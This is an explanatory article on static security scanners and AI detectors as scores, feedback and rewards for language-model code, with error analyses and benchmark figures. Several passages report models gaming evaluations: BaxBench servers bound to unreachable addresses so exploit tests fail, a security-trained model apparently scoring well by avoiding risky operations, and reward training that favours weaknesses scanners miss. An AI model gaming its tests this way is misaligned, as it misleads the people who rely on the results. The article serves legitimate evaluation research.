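# Static analysers and vulnerability scanners as evaluation and reward signals

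## How security scanners work and how they are used on AI-written code

A security scanner is a tool that reports possible security weaknesses in software. Most of the scanners that researchers run on AI-written code are static analysers, which read source code without running it. Each report, or alert, identifies a line of code and the rule it breaks. Software teams have long built these tools into their editors, code reviews and the automatic checks that new code must pass. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a growing share of that code, often with less human review, and scanners can judge large amounts of it with little effort. Researchers use scanners to grade models, developers pass the alerts back to a model so it can fix the code, and a training process can reward a model for code that raises no alerts. How far the results can be trusted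 depends on how often alerts mark real problems and how often scanners miss them.

Scanners usually label each alert with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types that the US non-profit MITRE maintains with government sponsorship. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Toolmakers and researchers use the list as a common vocabulary, and several benchmarks for secure code base their tasks on its entries.

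### One function, three analysers

The following Python function looks up a computer's network address by passing a command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

```python
import subprocess

def look_up(host):
    return subprocess.check_output("nslookup " + host, shell=True)
```

With `example.com` as the host, the function works as intended. But a Unix shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so a caller who supplies `example.com; ls` also gets a list of the server's files. MITRE's *CWE-78*, the entry for OS command injection, describes nearly this case, in which the programmer meant outside text to serve only as an argument to `nslookup` but did not prevent it from including another command. The usual repair avoids the shell and passes the program and its argument as separate items, `["nslookup", host]`, so that the semicolon is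 treated as part of the host name. Semgrep, a company that makes a scanner of the same name, also recommends this repair.

PyCQA's *Bandit*, a free scanner for Python, parses each file into a syntax tree, in which every call, string and operator is a node, and runs small checks on the nodes. In Bandit's source code, the check for this weakness flags calls to any of five functions in Python's `subprocess` module that switch the shell on. If the command is a plain string written out in full, the alert is low-severity, with the remark that the call "seems safe". Otherwise, it is high-severity. `look_up` gets a high-severity alert because `"nslookup " + host` joins two pieces. The check does not trace where `host` comes from, so the alert is the same whether a stranger typed the value into a web form or the programmer fixed it two lines earlier.

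Bandit still gives the repaired version low-severity alerts. One is a reminder to check for untrusted input, and another flags the use of `nslookup` without its full path. So whether the repaired program is scanner-clean, meaning that it raises no alert, depends on the lowest severity the user counts. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, counted only Bandit alerts of medium severity or higher.

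Semgrep uses declarative rules that resemble the code they match. The rule for this case, *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true*, flags any call that matches the pattern `subprocess.$FUNC(..., shell=True, ...)`, unless the command is a fixed string. `look_up` gets an alert labelled CWE-78, while the repaired version passes. The rule's metadata give Bandit's check as its origin, so the two tools' alerts on this line are hardly independent. The rule also comes with an automatic fix, which only changes `shell=True` to `shell=False`. On `look_up`, this fix clears the alert but breaks the function on Linux, because without a shell Python searches for a single program whose name is the entire string, including the space.

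Neither check establishes whether an outsider can choose `host`. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, is designed to determine this. It loads the program into a database and models it as a data-flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes the graph's nodes as program elements that carry values at run time, and its edges as the routes those values can take. The query for command injection, GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, searches the graph for a path from a source, such as a field in a web request, to a sink, here a function that executes a command.

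If a second function takes a host name from a web request and calls `look_up` with it, the path starts at the request field, enters `look_up` through the parameter `host`, continues into the joined string and ends at `check_output`. To follow this path, CodeQL needs global data flow, which traces values between functions, because local data flow stays within one function. It also needs taint tracking, which treats the joined string as tainted because it derives from `host`, even though it is a new value. If the second function uses the request only to choose from a fixed list of hosts, much as in the safe half of GitHub's own example, the query finds no path and raises no alert. The query also finds no path if `look_up` is alone in its file, because nothing there connects `host` to outside input. This matters for AI-written code because in many benchmarks, models write single functions.

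Semgrep also supports taint rules, so the tools differ less than the example suggests. The writer of a taint rule lists the sources, the sinks and the sanitisers (functions that make data harmless). According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, these rules follow data within one function, and only the Pro version follows it across several.

Dynamic scanners run the program instead of reading its code. If `look_up` were part of a web application, a scanner could send it a host name with a harmless extra command attached and search the response for that command's output. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watch for crashes and other misbehaviour. Both need code that runs, with its libraries in place, and can find only flaws that their inputs reach, but each finding comes with an input that triggers the flaw. MITRE rates dynamic analysis as moderately effective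 against command injection, and manual code review as highly effective if the reviewers have time to assess every risky operation.

### Why every scanner makes mistakes

Better engineering can reduce a scanner's errors but cannot remove them. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. (A question is trivial if the answer is the same for all programs.) The theorem applies to whether an outsider can make a program execute a command of their choice, because that is a question about the program's behaviour. It does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains `shell=True`, which a tool can always answer.

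No scanner can be right about every program. Suppose an insecure call is placed directly after any harmless program P. An attacker can reach the call only if P finishes, so a scanner that was right about every such combination could also determine which programs finish and which run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem still allows a scanner to be right about many programs, and even to guarantee that it avoids one kind of error. It can avoid misses by flagging everything it cannot prove safe, or avoid false alarms by flagging only what it can prove insecure. Scanners in everyday use tend to make both kinds of error. For command injection, MITRE attributes false alarms to tools that fail to recognise proper input validation, and misses to custom functions and outside libraries that execute commands indirectly, especially where the tool cannot access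 their source code. GitHub describes further difficulties with data-flow graphs: some calls get their target only at run time, several names can refer to the same memory, and the graph of a large program can take very long to compute. Fixed lists of sources and sinks also cause problems, because what counts as dangerous differs between kinds of application.

A single rule can both miss insecure code and flag secure code. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a CodeQL rule that looks for careless checks on web addresses. The rule caught two insecure versions of a function, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Rice's theorem does not establish how often such errors occur, and the rates vary widely with the code. Lunghi and colleagues found that scanners flagged about one in twenty of the insecure programs on one benchmark and at least four in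 five on another.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and independent checks

A correct alert shows that code contains a weakness, but that weakness may not be a vulnerability. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a specific instance of a weakness in a specific product, which someone can exploit to do harm. One of the examples that accompany Semgrep's shell rule is a script that passes its own command-line argument to the search program `grep` through the shell. The rule correctly flags the weakness, but a person who runs the script at their own keyboard gains nothing from it, because they could type any command anyway. With no change to the code, the weakness becomes a vulnerability if an administrator installs the script with special privileges or a web server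 calls it with text from visitors.

To measure how often a scanner's alerts correspond to real vulnerabilities, researchers need to judge the code's security without using that scanner. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, most clearly when they use the same scanner to guide a model and then to evaluate the code it writes.

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, checks the security of code by running it. It has 119 programming tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWE types. Functional tests check whether a program does its job, and security tests run the same program on hostile input and observe what happens. If an attacker could tie up a program with input that takes a long time to process, the test sets a time limit. If a C program might read or write outside its own memory, the researchers compile it with a tool that reports such accesses. They also wrote a secure and an insecure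 reference solution for each task. The secure one must pass every test, while the insecure one must pass the functional tests and fail at least one security test. This confirms that working code for the task can be insecure, and that it can be made secure without losing functionality. The task descriptions avoid words like "safe" so that they don't prompt the model to be careful.

The benchmark's main measure, func-sec@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes both sets of tests. If c of n sampled programs pass both, the estimate for a task is

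$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and CWEval averages this over all tasks. For a single attempt the expression reduces to c/n, the joint rate, which is the share of programs that both work and are secure.

Researchers had often tested function on one set of tasks and security on another, so a model could do well on both by writing good ordinary code and avoiding security-sensitive operations. Testing both on the same task prevents this. Peng and colleagues suspect that a version of the open model CodeLlama-7B, which other researchers had trained for security with a method called SafeCoder, had scored well in this way. On separate benchmarks, the trained model had written safer code without losing function. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked was 30.8% for the original model and 15.4% for the trained one, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to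 7.4%.

BaxBench extends the approach to whole applications. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes the backend of a web service, the part that runs on the server. The benchmark starts the server and sends it ordinary requests to test whether it works, and malicious requests that security experts developed for that scenario. One successful attack proves the application insecure, but an application that survives may still have a vulnerability for which nobody wrote an exploit. The share that survives is therefore an upper bound on the share that is secure. Lunghi and colleagues, who used 84 of the Python tasks, describe models that bind the server to an address that outside requests cannot reach. Both the functional tests and the exploits then fail, so the rate of successful attacks falls with no gain in security. Here too, the only informative measure is the share of applications that both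 work and survive the attacks.

Where no such tests exist, people can label the code by hand, and how well they agree seems to depend on the question. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had one reviewer decide whether each of 1,080 programs contained one particular CWE type, and a second reviewer repeat the work on 108 of them. Their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced software engineers the broader question of whether a program contained any vulnerability exploitable in the context of its task. The engineers gave the same answer for 33 of 50 programs, a kappa of 0.36, and most of their disagreements came from one being stricter than the other. The two studies used different programs and reviewers, so the comparison is loose,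 but a label of "secure" can clearly depend on who reviews the code.

For the benchmark without security tests, Lunghi and colleagues therefore used the language model GPT-5.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of the two engineers. Its verdicts matched one engineer's on 74% of the 50 programs and the other's on 72%, more often than the engineers' verdicts matched each other. This makes it a usable substitute for an expert, though its verdicts are about as uncertain as an expert's. Lunghi and colleagues chose this approach to keep Bandit and Semgrep out of the verdict, since those two scanners had helped to select the benchmark's tasks.

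### Score, feedback and reward

Researchers working on language models use scanner results as a score, as feedback or as a reward, and the same scanner error causes different problems in each use.

When a scanner scores a model's code, it runs once on finished programs, and the model's score is the share of programs without alerts. Scanner errors distort the score but don't change the code. Some false alarms may offset some misses in the total, which can make the scanner look more accurate than it is on individual programs.

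When a scanner's results are used as feedback, its alerts go back to the model, which rewrites the program. This can happen in rounds after a complete draft or, as in one method that Lunghi and colleagues tested, as soon as a new line raises an alert. A false alarm can lead the model to change code that was fine, and if the scanner misses a flaw, the model has no alert to act on.

When a scanner's results serve as a reward, training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that earned a high reward. A program whose weakness the scanner misses earns the same reward as a program without one. Because training repeats this process over many programs, weaknesses that the scanner consistently misses can shape what the model writes.

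Researchers commonly use scanners to score the security of generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed 2025 papers in leading software-engineering journals and conferences, and list nine studies of code generation. Five used CodeQL to check security, and four of those also used Bandit. Three others used SonarQube, which analyses general code quality as well as security. The ninth relied on human inspection without any such tool. The survey is small, and Firouzi and Ghafari acknowledge that practices may differ at the main security conferences, which it leaves out.

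Four of the eight studies that used a tool had no human inspection of the code. The other four did, but not always in a way that could correct the tool's errors. In one, the researchers reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones. This removed false alarms but could not find vulnerabilities the tools had missed, because the reviewers never saw programs without a warning. Another study counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it, which caught some of the missed vulnerabilities but kept all the false alarms. Firouzi and Ghafari add that studies with human review rarely explain how much the reviewers and the tools differed.

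## False alarms and missed weaknesses

Firouzi and Ghafari compared the results of CodeQL and Semgrep with the human labels on their 1,080 Python programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, and the labels cover only the CWE type that each task targets. GPT-4o then criticised and revised its own code, a method that had produced the most secure programs in earlier work, but 39% of the revised programs were still insecure.

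That 39% is the base rate, the share of programs in a sample that are insecure. Recall is the share of insecure programs that a scanner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of secure programs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. Some published studies confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the precision.

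Firouzi and Ghafari give rates, which can be converted to approximate counts. A base rate of 39% means about 421 programs were insecure and 659 were secure. CodeQL's recall was 0.34, so it flagged about 143 of the insecure programs and missed 278. Its precision was 0.67, so those 143 were two thirds of everything it flagged, and the other third, about 71, were false alarms. Semgrep's counts can be calculated the same way from its recall of 0.54 and precision of 0.52.

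| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, flagged (hits) | 143 | 227 |
| Insecure, not flagged (misses) | 278 | 194 |
| Secure, flagged (false alarms) | 71 | 210 |
| Secure, not flagged | 588 | 449 |
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 32% |
| Insecure share of programs not flagged | 32% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 68% | 63% |

Nearly a third of the programs that CodeQL passed had the weakness that the task was meant to provoke. They may have had other weaknesses too. Both scanners often reported CWE types other than the target, but nobody checked whether those alerts were right.

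Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, close to the 61% that were in fact secure, but it was wrong about 404 individual programs. The totals nearly matched because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms almost cancelled out. CodeQL was right about more individual programs, but it passed far too many, 80%, because it had four times as many misses as false alarms.

The last row of the table differs from the published text. Firouzi and Ghafari state that 61% of CodeQL's results and 65% of Semgrep's matched the labels, but their own recall and precision imply about 68% and 63%, a gap too large to come from rounding. The recall and precision also reproduce the published shares of programs that each scanner passed, so the error is more likely in the two agreement figures. The corrected figures put CodeQL ahead of Semgrep. Both still perform poorly, since a tool that never raised an alert would have matched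 the labels for 61% of these programs.

### How the base rate changes what an alert means

Semgrep's accurate total depended on the base rate. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, a scanner flags this share of all programs:

$$rb + f(1-b)$$

With Semgrep's rates, the result is close to *b* only when *b* is around 40%. If the rates were the same for other models, Semgrep would flag 34% of the programs from a model whose code was 10% insecure, and 50% from a model whose code was 80% insecure. A true difference of 70 percentage points would shrink to about 16.

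The base rate also determines how far to believe a single alert. Bayes' theorem gives the precision as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

CodeQL's precision on this sample is 67%, as the table shows. If only 5% of the programs had been insecure, with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would have been 14%, so six of every seven flags would have been false alarms. Precision measured on tasks that tend to lead models into mistakes is therefore weak evidence of precision on everyday code, where weaknesses are presumably rarer.

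The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of insecure programs for each secure one. An alert multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, which was about 3.2 for CodeQL and 1.7 for Semgrep. The absence of an alert multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which was about 0.74 for CodeQL and 0.68 for Semgrep. So a clean result from CodeQL lowered the chance that a program was insecure only from 39% to 32%. At a base rate of 5%, a clean result would lower it to just under 4%, and nearly all of the reassurance would come from the base rate.

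If a scanner flags the same fraction of secure and insecure programs, *r* equals *f* and its precision equals the base rate. Its alerts then carry no information about whether a program is secure. High recall alone is therefore not evidence that a scanner works, and neither is high precision on a sample where most programs are insecure.

### Benchmarks on which scanners miss almost everything or flag almost everything

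Lunghi and colleagues measured the combined recall and precision of Semgrep and Bandit on three benchmarks, each with an independent security check. They counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert, and they included only working programs, because a broken program can be useless and still raise no alerts. The false positive rates below follow from their published figures. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where it produced only 12 working applications.

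| Benchmark and model | Base rate | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% | 7.7% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% | 5.7% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 2.3% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 69.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
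| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 86.1% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% | 30.8% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 35.7% |

Recall ranges from 4% to 94%, although the scanners and their rules were the same throughout. Precision on SecEvalPlus is very high, but the base rate is high too. For the two Qwen models, the scanners' precision is no better than that of picking working programs at random. It is somewhat better than chance for DeepSeek's programs, but the scanners flagged only 12 of them.

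The low recall on SecEvalPlus comes largely from the benchmark's definition of security. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built SecEvalPlus as one half of CodeSecEval, the benchmark presented in *Toward Secure Code Generation*. SecEvalPlus has 140 Python tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness, and each task has functional tests and security tests. The security tests give the program invalid, empty or hostile input and require it to stop with a suitable error (an exception, in Python). Wang and colleagues base this requirement on the principle of fail-safe defaults, which says that a program should refuse to carry out an operation if it cannot determine whether the operation is safe.

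One published task on command injection asks for a function that lists the files in a directory. The insecure reference solution puts the directory name into a shell command, which Semgrep or Bandit would probably flag. But a model might write `sorted(os.listdir(directory))`, which uses no shell and so cannot be tricked into running a command. This version still fails two of the tests. It raises `FileNotFoundError` for an empty name, when the test accepts only `ValueError`, and for `None` it lists the current directory without raising an exception. These are real mistakes, because the task tells the model to raise an appropriate exception when it cannot finish. But neither is command injection, so a scanner that raised no alert would be right about that weakness.

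Other misses on SecEvalPlus are more serious. One of the 14 categories covers missing or faulty checks on who a user is and what they may do. A missing check leaves no suspicious line for a rule to match, and a scanner has no information about which operations the program's owner wanted to restrict. The recall of about 5% covers both these flaws and missing input checks of the `None` kind. It is fair evidence that scanners cannot replace these tests, but weak evidence that scanners miss 95% of what an attacker could use.

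*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite bias. It started with 12 areas of programming in which security mistakes are common, such as shell commands, database queries and file access. For each of the 298 combinations of up to three areas, a language model wrote a task that did not mention security. The researchers' pipeline kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep then raised an alert on GPT-4o-mini's solution. If neither scanner did, the pipeline reworded the task to encourage riskier choices and tried again, up to three times. Only four of the final tasks needed rewording. The published set has 101 tasks, and Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73.

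The selection depended on whether a scanner raised an alert, and nobody checked whether the alert was right. A task that regularly causes false alarms could therefore be selected as easily as one that leads to real weaknesses. For instance, many RiskyPy tasks require the program to request a web address known only at run time, and one Semgrep rule flags such requests. As a result, recall is high, but the false positive rate is nearly as high. The scanners flagged 90 of DeepSeek's 96 insecure programs and 99 of its 115 secure ones (both counts pool three runs of the same tasks). An alert raised the probability that a program was insecure from 45.5% to 47.6%.

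Even the recall of 80% to 94% is an overestimate. The selection removed tasks whose typical solutions triggered no alert, which are the tasks where scanners would have missed the most. Recall also counts any flagged insecure program as a hit, even if the alert doesn't concern the actual flaw. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues report that the scanner findings never include missing authorisation or cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send an unwanted request. They attribute this to the limits of general rules on stand-alone scripts.

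On BaxBench, which tests security by running exploits against a live server, the scanners did no better than chance on applications written by DeepSeek and slightly better than chance on those written by Qwen2.5-72B. The most frequent alert concerns a network setting that the task specification requires, so it appears on both secure and insecure applications. Closer analysis of the code would not prevent this false alarm, because the requirement is in the specification.

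### Exploits in scanner-clean programs

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked only at programs that scanners had passed and tried to attack them. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three public collections and kept the 654 that raised no alerts of any severity. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, read each file five times and proposed weaknesses. The researchers kept proposals that came up in at least three readings, which gave 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files.

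The same model, with different instructions and tools, then wrote attacks for each suspected weakness and ran them in an isolated environment. A crash did not count as success unless crashing was itself the weakness. For example, a path traversal attack had to reach a file outside the permitted directory. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs succeeded. The model confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files. Including 20 more that it partly confirmed, the number of affected files rises to 95, or 14.5% of the files with no scanner warnings.

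The 14.5% is closer in kind to the 32% and 30% for CodeQL and Semgrep in the first table, which give the share of unflagged programs that are insecure. It is not the scanners' miss rate, which is the share of insecure programs that they failed to flag. Calculating the miss rate would also require knowing how many of the 701 flagged files were insecure, which Pourleyli and colleagues did not test.

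The estimate of that share could be too high or too low. The model suspected nothing in 419 of the 654 files, so nobody attacked them. The attacks also failed on 208 suspected weaknesses, some of which may be exploitable under other conditions. On the other hand, the same model proposed the weaknesses and judged the evidence, so it could confirm its own mistakes. All 29 suspected cases in two closely related categories of weak random numbers passed the test, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that the proof often shows only that a generator is not cryptographic. That is a problem if the program uses the numbers for password-reset links, but not if it uses them to shuffle a playlist.

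The files also don't resemble ordinary code. RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs for testing AI agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. SecurityEval, the only one of the three collections built around code-writing tasks, had 37 suspected weaknesses, of which two were confirmed. Pourleyli and colleagues warn against using the overall figure to predict results on realistic tasks.

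The study gives more evidence about why scanners miss weaknesses. Neither scanner reported any weak password hashing (CWE-916) or anything in one of the two random-number categories (CWE-338) across the entire collection, but the model confirmed 9 and 15 cases, respectively. The scanners apparently had no rule that applied, or none that reported under those CWE numbers. A scanner can also miss many instances of a type of weakness it covers. Bandit reported path traversal and uncontrolled use of memory or computing time in some files, but the model confirmed 7 and 27 further cases, respectively, in files that both scanners had passed.

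Scanning all 1,355 files took 77 seconds, while finding and testing the suspected weaknesses in fewer than half of them took almost 29 hours of model time. This difference partly explains why researchers keep using scanners despite their errors.

### Scanners on human-written code

These problems predate language models. *Memoir* (2026) cites several studies in which false positive rates on real software projects often exceed 50%. This presumably means that more than half of the alerts were wrong, because a scanner that flagged more than half of all secure code would be unusable. Wang and colleagues cite work by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues in which static bug detectors found only 6 of 410 bugs.

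Researchers who test scanners on real projects often start from vulnerabilities already published under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability in a particular product, and count how many the scanner finds. They cannot easily calculate a false positive rate, because an alert that matches no known vulnerability may be a false alarm or a real vulnerability that nobody had reported.

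Recall on human-written code also depends on the types of weakness in the sample. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) compared scanners for Android apps on artificial examples and on real vulnerabilities, and found no significant difference in performance. It attributes this to both sets consisting mainly of weaknesses that show up as patterns in calls to sensitive functions. Most of the scanners also did markedly better when vulnerability types were weighted by how often they occur. The mix of weakness types differs far more between SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy. Recall seems to depend less on who wrote the code than on whether its weaknesses leave a recognisable pattern.

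### Language models as detectors

A language model can also judge whether a program is secure. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared two models used this way with three scanners, on programs written by a version of the open model Mistral-7B trained with SVEN, a method for making its code safer. The two models reported far more vulnerabilities than the scanners, so the researchers checked a random sample by hand. They give its size as 44, but the published counts for every detector add up to 42, with 21 insecure programs and 21 secure ones.

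| Detector | Insecure programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) | Correct verdicts (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Half of the 42 programs were insecure, and no detector judged more than 24 of them correctly, where coin tosses would average 21. The detectors made very different errors. CodeQL passed 40 programs, so as a scorer it would have rated the sample 95% secure. Llama passed none and would have rated it 0% secure. Qwen reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its log, although the program had no logging.

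Dai and colleagues describe the models' false positive rate as nearly 50%, but this is the share of flags that were wrong (18 of 38, or 47%, for Qwen). A false positive rate usually means the share of secure programs that were flagged, which is 18 of 21 (86%) for Qwen and 100% for Llama. The lower figure makes the models look far more selective than they were, because a detector that flags everything would also be wrong in half of its flags when half the programs are secure.

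Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, tested three scanners and three language models on ten small C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities. Average recall across the projects was 0.19 for SonarQube, 0.28 for CodeQL and 0.52 for Snyk Code, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for the models. The models also had higher average precision, at 0.72 to 0.78 compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for the scanners.

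The models' advantage in precision comes from the averaging. If a scanner raised no alerts on a project, Gnieciak and Szandala gave it a precision of zero there, even though it had raised no false alarms. Across all ten projects, 13 of SonarQube's 15 alerts were correct (87%), compared with 55 of GPT-4.1's 74 (74%). The models' advantage in recall is real, since GPT-4.1 found 55 of the 63 vulnerabilities and SonarQube found 13. The models' typical errors included reporting libraries as outdated when the project used the latest version, and naming the right file but the wrong lines.

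The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because every C# project contained at least one vulnerability, so a model that flagged every project could not wrongly flag a secure one. Half of Dai and colleagues' sample was secure, and Qwen and Llama failed on that half. Both models date from 2024, and their results may not carry over to current ones. GPT-5.1, which Lunghi and colleagues used as a judge, did considerably better on RiskyPy programs. Its verdict matched that of two human engineers on 28 of the 33 programs where the engineers agreed. Before trusting a model as a judge, researchers need to compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample with many secure programs, using the same model and question they intend to use.

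### How far the labels can be trusted

Each of these error rates compares a detector's output with a label, and the label can be wrong or disputed. Dai and colleagues give an example of a weakness that CodeQL missed. The task was to run a backup script that the user provides and log the result. The generated program passes the script's name to the shell `bash`, and the researchers label this as command injection because nothing checks the script for malicious commands. But the task asks the program to run the user's script. A reviewer would call the program insecure if they had in mind a web service open to strangers, but might not if they had in mind an administrator's own machine, so whether CodeQL made an error here depends on who labels the program.

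Reviewers agree far more on narrow questions than on broad ones. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.94 when they only had to decide whether one named CWE type was present. Lunghi and colleagues' two engineers reached 0.36 when deciding whether a program contained anything exploitable in context. Firouzi and Ghafari don't make clear whether the 0.94 was calculated before or after their reviewers discussed disagreements, so the reviewers may have agreed less when judging independently.

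The 0.36 shows how much depends on strictness. One of Lunghi and colleagues' engineers called 30 of the 50 programs secure and the other only 17. Two people with those habits would agree on about 47% of programs even if they labelled at random. Kappa measures how far the actual agreement, here 66%, exceeds this, as a share of the possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.47}{1 - 0.47} \approx 0.36$$

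One engineer labelled 40% of the programs insecure, and the other labelled 66% insecure. On RiskyPy, an alert raised the probability that a program was insecure by only two to four percentage points. The estimated security of this code therefore depends far more on which engineer reviewed it than on whether it triggered an alert.

There is similar doubt about which programs work, which matters because the recall and precision figures cover only working programs. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had three experienced Python programmers judge whether 30 programs did their job. The strictest rejected 24 and the most lenient rejected 3, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.09, barely above chance agreement. The researchers' model judge matched the majority verdict on 26 of 29 programs, but that verdict is not a very firm standard because the programmers disagreed so much.

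Unreliable labels make a scanner look less informative than it is, because random label errors narrow the gap between its measured recall and false positive rate. But they are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results on RiskyPy. Suppose that half of the programs were insecure and a scanner classified every program correctly, but the judge's labels were correct only 73% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.1 agreed with either engineer. If the judge's errors were random, the scanner's measured recall would be 73% and its false positive rate 27%, a gap of 46 percentage points. Lunghi and colleagues' figures imply gaps of between 8 and 10 points.

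## Disagreement between scanners

Scanners can differ widely in how secure they rate the same code. Dai and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained for security with SafeCoder, on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. CodeQL passed 98.8% of the resulting programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

The scanners also reported different weaknesses. CodeQL's few alerts fell under four CWE types. The most frequent finding was CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, which Bearer reported 200 times. If each of those alerts concerned a different program, they would cover about half of the programs that Bearer flagged. Bandit reported nothing under CWE-328 (weak hash functions) or CWE-916 (password hashes that are too quick to compute), although Bearer or CodeQL did. Some of these differences may only be in labelling, because the three types are closely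 related and a program that stores passwords with the outdated hash function MD5 could reasonably be given any of them. But labelling can't explain the gap between 14 and 395 flagged programs, because a program counts as flagged whatever its alert is labelled.

### Rankings that depend on the scanner

Scanners can differ in how they rank models as well as in how strict they are, and for many purposes the ranking is what matters. PromSec repeatedly rewrites a prompt until a scanner, usually Bandit, has nothing left to report. Dai and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral-7B on SecCodePLT+, a set of 1,201 Python tasks. PromSec made both models' code less secure according to alerts from Bearer, another scanner, but more secure according to Bandit's. Bandit is not a neutral measure of PromSec, since the method works towards clearing Bandit's alerts.

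Scanners also disagree about methods that don't use Bandit. For Mistral-7B on BigCodeBench, Bandit gave lower scores to three security methods (SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+) than to the unmodified model, while Bearer did so only for CodeGuard+.

For two OpenAI models, Dai and colleagues give exact scores. The table shows how PromSec changed the share of scanner-clean programs, in percentage points.

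| Model and task set | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, BigCodeBench | +0.1 | +8.8 | +9.2 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 0.0 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT+ | −0.2 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

For GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, Bearer passed 53 more programs with PromSec than without it, and Bandit passed three fewer. A drop of three is too small to count as a real reversal, but a researcher using only Bandit would have concluded that PromSec did nothing. CodeQL's scores barely change in any row. It passed about 99% of the programs both with and without PromSec, which leaves almost no room to detect differences between models or methods.

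Scanners disagree on C and C++ code as well as Python. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's lists of weaknesses in C and C++. Ten models answered each prompt twice, once as a plain assistant and once with an instruction that stressed security. Across more than 1,600 files, CodeQL reported 38 CWE types, Snyk Code 13, and CodeShield, a scanner that Meta built for AI-written code, 3. No type was common to all three. The published overlap between CodeQL and Snyk Code is three types. It omits a form of path traversal that both tools reported, probably because CodeQL writes it as CWE-023 and Snyk Code as CWE-23. With it included, 6 of 48 types were reported by more than one scanner.

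The two scanners also ordered the models differently here. Under the plain instruction, CodeQL flagged the largest share of files from Gemini 1.5 Pro (34%) and the smallest from Llama2-7B (10%). Snyk Code raised no alerts on Gemini's code and reported more CWE types for Llama2-7B than for any other model. Snyk Code is not always the less sensitive scanner, since its recall was nearly twice CodeQL's in the C# projects that Gnieciak and Szandala tested.

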